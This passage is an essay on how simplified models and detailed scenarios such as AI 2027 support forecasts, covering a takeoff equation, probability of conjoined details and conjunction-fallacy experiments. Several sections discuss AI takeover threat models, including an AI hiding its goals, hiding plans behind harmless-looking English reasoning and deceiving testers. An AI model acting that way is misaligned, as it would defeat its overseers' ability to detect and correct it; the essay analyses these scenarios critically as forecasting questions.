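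Travis McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice. On McKenna's reading, they want to explain why so many different systems behave alike, rather than why any one system behaves as it does. Neither the water nor the grid has to explain the other, because the averaging procedure accounts for both. McKenna grants that belonging to the class may be a common feature, but thinks citing it explains little without the procedure. The extra questions also need answers. Without them, the match between the grid and the fluid might be a coincidence, and an engineer wouldn't know how far to rely on it.

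McKenna's worry about coincidence is serious for AI forecasting. A physicist can prove that the shape of the molecules has no effect on the large-scale flow, but a forecaster who leaves politics out of a model of AI progress has no similar way to prove that politics makes no difference. So even the simplest model of takeoff is not yet a minimal model explanation in Batterman and Rice's sense, though it may be one in Weisberg's sense if it happens to keep the right factors.

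### Learning without resemblance

Grüne-Yanoff sets a weaker requirement in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013). He argues that we can learn from a model even if nobody has established that it resembles any real system. We learn from a model, in his sense, when we change our confidence in a hypothesis about the world and can justify the change by referring to the model. Schelling did not claim that his board represented an actual neighbourhood, or that people move house by his rule. He offered evidence for only one ingredient, the preference not to be in the minority, which he illustrated with restaurants, clubs and classrooms. Even so, his model gave anyone who was confident that racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation a reason to be less confident.

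Roberto Fumagalli disagreed in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), arguing that we can't learn about real things from a minimal model unless we add information or assumptions about them. He seems right about the coins. If people never moved house, or didn't care who their neighbours were, the coins would still form blocks, but we would learn nothing about cities from them.

Grüne-Yanoff accepts part of this, since he says we learn from a model together with our background knowledge, not from the model alone. He and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling later suggested that the two sides had confused what our knowledge leaves open with what the world allows. Fumagalli replies in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* that this distinction is not enough to defend the stronger claim. A model that resembles nothing can't by itself justify a belief about what the world allows, although a highly simplified model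 with some link to its target might.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks from the titles. Both sides can accept that the coins, plus some ordinary facts about people, justify a change of belief. They disagree about whether to credit the model for that change if the facts are what connect it to the world. Someone reading a forecast only needs to know that both the model and the facts are necessary. An equation about AI progress can refute a claim that something must happen, but it can support a prediction only when combined with evidence about real AI research.

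### Credible worlds

Sugden thinks Schelling wanted to tell us something about real cities as well as refute a claim. If people lived on a grid, came in two colours and moved by Schelling's rule, they would tend to end up segregated. But real people don't live under these conditions, so the conclusion about real cities does not follow logically.

Sugden's solution is to treat the board as one more city. Someone who knows that Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit are segregated may reasonably expect Cleveland to be segregated too. This inference relies on the cities being similar, and Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any closer to Baltimore's than to the board's. He concludes that we can infer things about real cities from an imaginary one if it is credible, meaning that we can accept it as a city that could exist.

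Sugden compares this to the credibility of a realistic novel. If the plot needs a middle-aged Englishman, the novelist can invent a 48-year-old called Frank who lives in Ipswich, and no sensible reader will object that Frank doesn't exist. But readers will object if he acts out of character. A model has the equivalent fault if it mixes assumptions arbitrarily, for example by having people reason brilliantly in one part and follow crude rules of thumb in another. Sugden then suspects that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result. The assumptions also have to fit what we know about how causes work in the real world.

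These tests work well for scenarios. OpenBrain's name and the exact 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* are like Frank's age, so it would be silly to complain about them. It is much fairer to ask whether leaders clever enough to win the race would keep using an AI they suspected of plotting against them. *AI 2027* works toward a chosen outcome in its slowdown ending, which makes that ending more open to Sugden's suspicion than the race ending.

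A story can pass such tests and still describe something impossible, as *The Minority Report* may do. Sjölin Wirling's *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* (2021) also mentions an early twentieth-century science fiction story about a huge generator that disturbs the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. A reader at the time might have found the story perfectly credible, even though the ether does not exist.

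Sjölin Wirling points out that if credibility in models is stricter than credibility in novels, people's experience with novels is no longer a reason to think they are good at recognising it. One could instead require the person judging the model to have the right background knowledge, but it is hard to say what that knowledge is. The laws of physics are too permissive, since nobody doubted that they allowed segregation without racism, and the social sciences have few strict laws. Some models avoid the problem because they belong to a well-tested theory, but Schelling's model does not belong to one.

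A realistic narrative is partly in the same position. The parts of *AI 2027* about computer networks and office politics are supported by more than seeming credible, but nobody has any experience of a machine like Agent-4. Readers who find its behaviour natural are like people who read about the ether in 1910, and readers who find it absurd may be just as wrong. The accuracy of the familiar parts is no help in judging Agent-4, because an author can be right about export controls and wrong about what a superhuman AI would want.

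### A minimal model of takeoff

The idea behind many AI scenarios is that AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves research further. A minimal model can show when this loop speeds up. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research done so far. In suitable units,

S = R^r

The exponent r is the return to research. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) explains, a return of 1 means that doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, and a return of 2 means that doubling the input quadruples it. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that research proceeds at a rate proportional to S:

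dR/dt = kS

Here k is a constant that sets how fast the process starts. To double S, the total amount of research R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. But the software is now twice as good, so the research also goes twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

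times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last but happens at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. The table gives the number of months for each doubling if the first one takes a year.

| Doubling of software | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
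|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| All five | 372 | 60 | 34 |

The doubling times in the last column shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.71) months, or about 41 months with the unrounded factor. The model's software level grows without limit as the end of that period approaches.

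This establishes that acceleration requires r to be greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the outcome "foom" if progress speeds up and "fizzle" if it slows down, using terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The condition also appears in richer models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes returns in efficiency from returns in capability, and finds that an explosion occurs if and only if what it calls the binding returns exceed 1.

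Like Schelling's coins, the model refutes some claims about what must happen. When r is 2, AI progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find, with each doubling taking 41% more research than the last. This is a counterexample to the argument, sometimes made, that progress has to slow down because researchers can make each discovery only once and have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data. An AI that can improve itself also doesn't have to improve explosively. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last even though AI does all the research.

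### What the equations leave open

The model does not determine the value of r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that good estimates of r for frontier AI are hard to get. It cites the most detailed study available, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, as evidence that returns might be high enough for explosive growth, but considers it inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more critical, attributing the disagreement among experts mainly to flawed data and models.

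Even knowing that r is greater than 1 would not be enough to predict a fast takeoff. If the first doubling takes 12 months, growth becomes unbounded after about 58 months when r is 1.5, but only after more than 16 years when r is 1.1. A small error in r can therefore move the date by a decade, and a model this simple can't correct the error.

The model also doesn't rule out that something else will intervene. Suppose that r is 2, but each doubling also requires a three-month wait while a new system is trained. The doublings then take 15 months, 11.5 months, 9 months and so on, but never less than three months. Progress still speeds up, but it never becomes unbounded. Even a one-day wait per doubling has the same effect, because infinitely many doublings would take infinitely many days.

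The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls this kind of case a singular limit, where an idealised system behaves differently from the less idealised systems close to it. The model produces infinite growth after 41 months because it leaves out all delays, so nobody should believe that result. But much of the practical conclusion still holds with a short delay. Ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times better, take about 40 months with no delay. A one-day delay per doubling adds only ten days, whereas a three-month delay adds two and a half years. Varying the delay shows which of the model's results we can rely on.

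### What a story hides and what it exposes

*AI 2027* contains the same loop as the equations, along with a theft, a rival, a leak and a divided committee, and it is hard to tell how much any of these additions contributes to the ending. In the equations, we can change r from 2 to 0.5, keep everything else fixed and see the acceleration disappear.

George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, which Sugden discusses alongside Schelling's, shows how useful this is. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Everyone could gain from trade, but only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of $1,000, owners will sell only the cars they value at less than $1,000. Those cars are worth $500 to them on average, and therefore $750 to buyers, so no buyer will pay $1,000. The same is true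 at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

Akerlof then changed one assumption. If the owners know no more than the buyers, the average car is worth $1,000 to an owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and they can trade at any price in between. Nothing else changed, so we know that the owners' extra knowledge had stopped the trade.

The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a single vote, but the slowdown ending also adds outside experts, more computing power and a replacement AI that turns out to be aligned. A reader can't tell whether the vote would have saved anyone without these additions.

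A detailed story has the advantage of exposing what a simple model leaves out. The equations assume that research speeds up in proportion to software, and nothing in them would reveal a shortage of chips. Someone who writes the story month by month may discover that shortage when dividing up the company's chips. The writer must also decide who approves the next training run, what rivals do, and why nobody stops the project. Any of these steps could show that the equations lack an important factor.

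A forecaster could work through a detailed story first and then use a simple model. In the story, they might notice that every new system has to wait for a training run, which would be much harder to spot in the equations. They could then add that wait to the equations to see how much difference it makes, since its effect would be much harder to judge from the story.

### How a story could earn a model's credit

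Robustness is the extent to which an outcome stays the same when the assumptions or details change. Sugden considers it one of the main reasons for trusting a simple model. He has tried Schelling's segregation model with various preferences, and is fairly confident that it would also work on a board of triangles or hexagons. The segregation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the board being made of squares.

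Authors could test a story in the same way by rewriting it with different details. For example, they could write eight versions by varying whether China steals the model, whether the rivals are one month or nine months behind, and whether anyone leaks the memo. If the AI takes over in all eight, not believing in the theft is no reason to dismiss the ending. If it takes over only in the four versions where the rivals are one month behind, competition is an essential step, and a government that wants to prevent a takeover should pay attention to it.

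The eight versions could earn credit for showing what would cause what, as a good minimal model does. They would not show how likely a takeover is, because the authors chose them to isolate causes rather than to reflect the odds.

But anyone who follows Schelling's rule can check what the coins do, whereas a story's author decides what the characters do. Eight versions by one author may show only that the author's opinion is robust. It would help to write down rules in advance, such as how large a lead OpenBrain needs before its leaders will agree to a pause, and apply them to every version. Different writers could also each write a version without seeing the others' endings. Tabletop exercises could serve the same purpose if the organisers changed one thing about the starting position between games.

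An assumption that all the versions share is harder to deal with. Sugden points out that robustness arguments compare models only with other models, so something else has to connect the models to the world. In Schelling's case, there is independent evidence that people dislike being heavily outnumbered. If all eight versions of a takeover story assume that r is well above 1, their agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

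Writing a version of the story without that assumption would at least show how much depends on it. If r were 0.5 in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 would arrive much later, if at all. Its developers might have years to examine its predecessors, and the new version would have to specify whether the committee still voted to carry on.

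## What does each added detail do to a scenario's probability?

Rewriting a story with different details can show what its ending depends on, but not how likely the story is. Under the conjunction rule, an added detail can never make a story more probable, and it leaves the probability unchanged only if the rest of the story already made it certain. Each detail may cost little, but the costs multiply:

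| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A reader who thinks each step of a ten-step story is 90% likely, given the steps before it, should think the whole story is only about 35% likely. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, suggests in *Burdensome Details* that we count improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A detail with a 1 in 2 chance adds one bit, and a detail with a 1 in 16 chance adds four. If the two are independent, together they add five bits, for a probability of 1 in 32. He also wants readers to ask how anyone knows each detail. For example, evidence that an arms race is likely doesn't show that China will start it by rejecting a treaty.

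### Steps that share a cause

The percentages in the table are conditional. People often multiply unconditional probabilities instead, which can give a very different answer when the steps have a common cause.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. Each of ten steps has a 98% chance of happening on time if it is easy, and a 62% chance if it is hard. All ten steps then happen on time 82% of the time if AI is easy and less than 1% of the time if it is hard, which averages to about 41%. Multiplying the ten steps' overall chances, 80% each, would wrongly give 11%.

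Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer here because it ignores what the forecaster would learn from each success. The first success is evidence that AI is easy, so it raises the chance of the next step from 80% to 84%. After nine successes, the tenth step has a 97% chance.

Eli Lifland told Filan about a similar link. If AI fully automates coding within a year, that suggests the job took less computing power and fewer new methods than many people expected. The remaining distance to superintelligence is then probably shorter too. The early date and the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* are therefore more likely to occur together than a critic would calculate by treating them as independent.

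Dependence can also lower a conditional probability. For example, if one theft leads a company to tighten its security, a second theft becomes less likely.

### The exact story, its family and its outcome

A scenario's probability also depends on what would count as its coming true. The numbers below are invented:

| What comes true | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The exact story | Every event in the race ending, including the 6–4 vote | Almost 0% |
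| The family of similar stories | A leading company's AI automates research, hides its goals, stays in use because of rivals, and takes control around 2030 | 2% |
| The outcome | AI takes control from humans by 2050, by any route | 17% |

The 17% assumes that AI has a 15% chance of taking control by 2050 if nothing in the family happens. Every story in the family ends in a takeover, so the total is

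0.02 + 0.98 × 0.15 = 0.167

If a critic then proved that no story in the family could happen, this reader's estimate of a takeover should fall only from about 17% to 15%. Another reader might also give the family 2%, but put the chance of AI taking control any other way at 0.1%. The same proof would cut that reader's total from 2.1% to 0.1%. The two readers disagree only about takeovers outside the family, so they need evidence other than the scenario to settle their disagreement.

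Authors usually want readers to believe something about the family or the outcome. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* observed that most people who write detailed futures mean "something like this will happen", and that some readers mistake the fictional details for the claim. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, rejected the details but accepted the outcome. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he doubted that one American company would be clearly ahead, that China would fall behind, and that Chinese spies would steal Agent-2 by February 2027. He still thought humans would probably lose control of the Earth, most likely in 2028.

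The outcome also needs a clear definition. Takeover and extinction are easy to confuse because *AI 2027* ends with both. But Lifland told Filan that he gave less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, since keeping them alive might take very few resources.

### Does AI 2027 need too many things to go its way?

The best-known version of this objection is in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a "house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it needs eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. Multiplying those chances gives a probability of about 1 in 26 billion.

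This conclusion is hard to dispute for the exact story, and the scenario's writers would not claim much more for that story. The conclusion applies to takeover in general only if every route to takeover needs the same eight things. Marcus did not number his eight conditions, but his essay casts doubt on at least seven, and much more depends on some of them than on others.

Marcus doubted that AI agents would be reliable enough to advance AI research by the end of 2025, because very few major advances go from conception to full use in six months. If reliable agents arrive late, the later events move back, but most of them can still happen. Steven Novella, a neurologist, made this point in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), where he called the scenario unlikely but asked whether adding 20 years to it would make anyone feel much better. A delay should help a little. Harms recalled Kokotajlo saying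 that things are much more likely to go well if superintelligence arrives after 2030. Agents have also improved greatly since Marcus wrote. In the interview with Lifland, Filan, who then worked at METR, said that the best models had about a 50% chance of completing coding tasks that take a person 14 hours. Lifland thought that a year earlier the task length had been about two hours.

Two of the conditions are technical breakthroughs. Agent-2 never stops learning, and Agent-3 thinks in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Marcus saw no explanation of how anyone would achieve either. But a takeover doesn't need either one. Developers could keep training new versions instead, and an AI could hide its plans behind English reasoning that looks harmless.

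Marcus's point about training data is harder to answer. Companies can generate endless maths and coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an answer about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. One possible reply is that AI research consists largely of code and experiments, which are easier to check. But research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, and that judgement is slow and expensive to test. Any scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself depends on solving this problem.

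Marcus also objected that following instructions has not given any language model drives of its own in a deep sense. AI 2027 expresses doubt about the exact goals it gives Agent-4, but many other goals would lead to the same ending. This doesn't answer Marcus, who doubts that such systems will have any lasting goals at all. The experiments in which models deceived their testers are some evidence against his view, but they don't show that a model would keep a goal for months.

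The story also relies on particular political choices, such as the committee's vote, but other routes could lead to the same outcome, which makes that outcome more likely. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous systems, and each has a 60% chance of stopping when it sees a warning. If they decide independently, the chance that all three stop is only 22%. But a single scare or government order could stop all of them at once, so the actual chance might be much higher.

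Finally, Marcus doubted that humans would be defeated without fighting back, or that car factories could easily switch to making robots. Lifland considers the ending "overdetermined" once everyone relies on misaligned AIs to run things, with the biological weapon just one way it might happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise say that their overall forecast does not depend on AI being good at manipulating people. This reply works for the method of attack, but it assumes people have already handed over control.

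Even if there are many routes to the outcome, they all require at least three conditions. AI has to become good at research in ways that are hard to check, it has to acquire lasting goals that conflict with ours, and people have to let it gain control. If these conditions are independent and each has a 5% probability, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000. If each has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the chance is 1 in 8. Marcus's tiny number therefore came mostly from assuming 5% and independence, and he argued for neither assumption. Still, he was right that the authors should have estimated a probability for each major step.

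Another critic's *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* takes a similar view of the story's structure. It separates core disagreements from minor details, and says several of the minor details don't affect the scenario much. It finds most scenes realistic, given the ones before, but identifies three or four "fast-forward" moments when the scenario inserts science-fiction technology. A reader with limited time should examine those moments first.

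### How multiplying can make anything look improbable

Yudkowsky also warned against the opposite mistake. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticised the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had survived four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

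According to Yudkowsky, such arguments tend to go wrong in three ways. People use unconditional probabilities for each stage, or update too little on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. They forget that there may be other routes to the same result. They also dislike giving extreme probabilities, so adding stages can drive the overall probability as low as a skeptic wants.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that someone frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He also argued that working through the stages helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. Businesses use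 the same method to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he said it works much better than guessing the total.

Kaufman seems right that the method is sound, but conditioning is harder than it looks. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that someone would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large, successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people, so the later probabilities should rise.

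We can test a staged estimate by splitting one of its steps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will keep using an AI it suspects. That might require the leaders to doubt the evidence, the board to support them, and the government to stay out of it. If the forecaster gives each of these a 50% chance, the probability of the original step drops to 12.5%, although nothing about the company has changed. To be consistent, the three conditional probabilities must multiply to 50%, which means about 79% each if they are equal. People who won't give numbers that high will find every long argument improbable.

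Yudkowsky's warning applies when someone uses a list of stages to dismiss an outcome that could happen in other ways, or multiplies probabilities for each stage without assuming the earlier stages have happened. It doesn't make the exact story more likely, because that story still needs every step. People who expect the outcome can make the reverse mistake of listing routes to it until it looks likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten need an AI with lasting goals of its own, they aren't independent, and the total can't exceed the chance that such an AI exists.

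### Why a likely story can still be too smooth

Harms had a different complaint, that *AI 2027* is "unrealistically smooth". Over several years there will probably be a war, a terrorist attack, a scandal or a drastic new law, and the story leaves out most such shocks. He thought some surprises would speed AI up, but others would slow it down by more. If a project has one year left, a discovery can save at most a year, whereas a war that destroys the chip factories in Taiwan could delay it by many years.

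Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this. In their illustration, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, so a writer who always picks the likelier event leaves out all three. Suppose, to continue the example, that the three are independent, that AGI arrives in 2027 without any of them, and that each one delays it by two years:

| Shocks | AGI arrives | Probability |
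|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 34% |
| One | 2029 | 44% |
| Two | 2031 | 19% |
| Three | 2033 | 3% |

The smooth story is the most likely single story, at 34%. A story with only a war, for example, has a 15% chance. But 2029 is a more likely date than the smooth story's 2027, because three different stories lead to 2029. A writer who chooses the most likely story can therefore still get the most likely date wrong.

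Ordinary delays have a similar effect. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so a scenario based on the medians would have the project finish in two. But the project has only a 36% chance of finishing that soon, and its median length is six years. Lifland's own forecasts show a milder version of this effect. His median dates for automated coding and AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years.

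Some shocks matter less. One critic estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 17% increase in cost would offset about six weeks of growth, though they allowed for a delay of a few months. A correction for smoothness should therefore focus on shocks that could stop investment or the supply of chips. This correction makes the story's dates less likely, but it has much less bearing on whether AI eventually takes over.

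### When a detail should raise a reader's estimate

Reading a detailed story can still reasonably make its outcome seem more likely, because the story may give the reader new evidence. The conjunction rule only compares two claims on the same evidence.

Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance that China will steal a leading American model by the end of 2027, because she thinks copying such a large file would take weeks and someone would notice. She then reads the technical note to *AI 2027*, in which spies copy the model in under two hours. If she checks the figures and they are right, her reason for doubt was mistaken, and she might reasonably raise her estimate to 15%. The exact theft in the story, with its 25 servers and February date, is still much less likely than that.

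Other details only narrow the claim. The name OpenBrain, the month of the theft and the size of the committee's majority make the story easier to picture, but they give no reason to expect a theft or a takeover. Experiments suggest that such details can make a story seem more likely anyway. Marcus noticed a less obvious case, where the scenario reports that the President has seen Agent-3 in a briefing instead of explaining how Agent-3 works. The briefing can make Agent-3 seem more real without giving the reader any reason to think someone could build it.

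To tell the difference, the reader can ask what she would have concluded if the detail had been the opposite. If the President had not seen Agent-3, the reader would have just as much reason to think that a company could build it. But if her check had shown that the copying would take three weeks and set off several alarms, she should have considered the theft less likely.

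## Do detailed stories seem more likely than they are?

Few readers check a story's details one by one. Psychologists have studied how people judge a story's likelihood without doing this, and some of their best-known experiments used short scenarios about world events.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a July 1982 survey of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second group's averaged 0.47%, although the second outcome can't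 be more likely than the first because it requires both an invasion and the same suspension of relations.

The same forecasters answered a question about oil, and 245 Canadian students answered one about a flood. In each case, the group that read about a cause gave the higher probability:

| Outcome | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
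| 30% fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. The differences are small in percentage points, but a government that budgeted for a diplomatic break in proportion to its estimated probability would spend more than three times as much if the scenario mentioned Poland.

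The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it. Tversky and Kahneman used the word "fallacy" only when people compared the two directly. They used "conjunction error" when one group rated the combination as more probable than a separate group rated the single event.

### Why a cause is so convincing

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people more naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. A diplomatic break seems quite likely if Soviet tanks are already in Warsaw. That judgment then raises the forecaster's estimate for the whole story, even though the forecaster knows that an invasion is unlikely.

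Another experiment tested whether the causal link was responsible. The researchers told students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the adult men of British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. Other students got a version in which Mr F. had the heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. Only 29% of them chose the combination. Heart attacks and men over 55 were as common as before, but Mr G.'s age could not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

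Adding a cause does most to make a story seem likely when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely itself, and would not have occurred to the reader. In one problem, the police are investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One group of students ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee, and a second group ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23% thought he was more likely to have committed the killing than to be a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. The motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, but it also explains a crime that had seemed out of character. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller in the oil question because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

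People make the same mistake when a detail fits a character. In the most famous problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% said that she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda does not seem like a bank teller, and making her a feminist improves the match. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

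Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability. But they warned that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading". One reason was that a story makes an outcome seem more likely when it comes about through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that works. A plan can also fail in many ways, but each is unlikely, so no single story about a failure will sound as convincing.

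### Which answer was wrong?

The Istanbul answers can't all be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group made the mistake. The people who judged the break in relations alone may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, the other group learned from the scenario one way the break could happen.

Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 versions of 1983. The Soviet Union invades Poland in 20 of them, and relations break down in five of those 20. Relations also break down in three of the other 980, for unrelated reasons. The probability of a break is then 0.8%, and the probability of both an invasion and a break is 0.5%. A colleague who agrees about everything else but forgets Poland would put the probability of a break at 0.3%. As with the groups in Istanbul, the estimate for both events would be higher than the estimate for a break alone, but the wrong estimate would be the 0.3%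 from the colleague, who had not read the scenario.

Even then, the two groups together have made an error, because a forecaster should have considered Poland without being told. But people may be underestimating bare outcomes rather than overestimating stories, and Tversky and Kahneman allowed for both possibilities.

Some psychologists distrust any comparison between separate groups. Michael Birnbaum showed in 1999 that people asked to rate how large 9 is gave it a higher average rating than a separate group gave 221. Presumably the first group compared 9 with single digits and the second compared 221 with three-digit numbers, so the higher rating doesn't mean anyone believes 9 is larger. This objection is weaker for the Istanbul study because its forecasters chose from a scale marked in percentages, and 1% means the same to both groups.

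Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, found that people are much better at ranking a broad category above a narrower one within it when they see both. They asked how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel would be seven-letter words ending in "ing", and how many would be seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every word in the first group is also in the second. People who saw only one question estimated, on average, 425 words ending in "ing" or 212 with "n" in sixth place. Those who saw both estimated 282 and 457, and only 26% of them gave "ing" the higher estimate.

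Hertwig and Gigerenzer took this as a reason not to accuse people of inconsistency when each person had seen only one of the two versions. That seems fair as a point about people's rationality. But Tversky and Kahneman had already pointed out that ordinary life rarely presents both. A person reading a scenario sees the detailed version and has to think of the plain one herself.

### What do people mean by "probable"?

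Hertwig and Gigerenzer also argued that many people who seem to break the conjunction rule have understood the question differently. In everyday English, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "believable". Listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for saying something. If the Linda problem asked only about mathematical probability, her description would be irrelevant, because she is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller whatever she is like. So people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

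To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual mistake. The students then explained the question to an imaginary person who did not know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". The most common paraphrase overall was "possibility".

In a second study, the researchers first asked some students how well Linda matched their idea of a bank teller, a feminist, and both. These students had already used the description to answer that question, so they had reason to think the later question about probability meant something different. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

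Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities had an even larger effect. The students read about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists, and how many were both. None of 20 students made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When the researchers mentioned the 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, picked from them at random, was a bank teller, the error rate was 67%. The word "probability" therefore seems to have mattered more than the mention of a group.

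Someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" next to "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" may wrongly take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. About a third of the Munich students said they had understood it this way.

Misunderstanding can't explain the whole effect. When Tversky and Kahneman offered students a hypothetical $10 bet on either statement about Linda, without using the word "probability", 56% still bet on the feminist bank teller. That is much lower than 85%, but the choice is strange for someone who understands that the other bet wins whenever this one does.

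The misreading of "bank teller" also can't explain the Istanbul results, because nobody there saw both versions. Answering in percentages should have discouraged the forecasters from reading "probability" as "plausibility", but it may not have prevented this, since the students with the 67% error rate also gave numerical estimates.

### A joint test by opponents

Ralph Hertwig suspected that even "and" was ambiguous. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most of the guests will be one or the other, not both. In an unpublished 1997 experiment, people estimated that of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". But they estimated that only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", which is consistent with the conjunction rule.

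Kahneman disagreed, and he and Hertwig designed new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists", a clumsy phrase that can only mean women who are both. Hertwig predicted that the second phrase would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. Each participant saw one version and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda it described. The experiments differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, participants also judged.

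| Other categories | Bank tellers | "And" | "And are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| None | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Five | 14 | 26 | 23 |

Kahneman's prediction held when people were also asked about other categories, and Hertwig's held when they weren't, which neither had expected. Kahneman suggested that people who see a single category think about its wording more carefully, while people who compare several go by resemblance. Hertwig pointed out that adding five categories had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, from 21 to 14, and had barely changed the estimate for "and are". He thought researchers could make the error appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask about.

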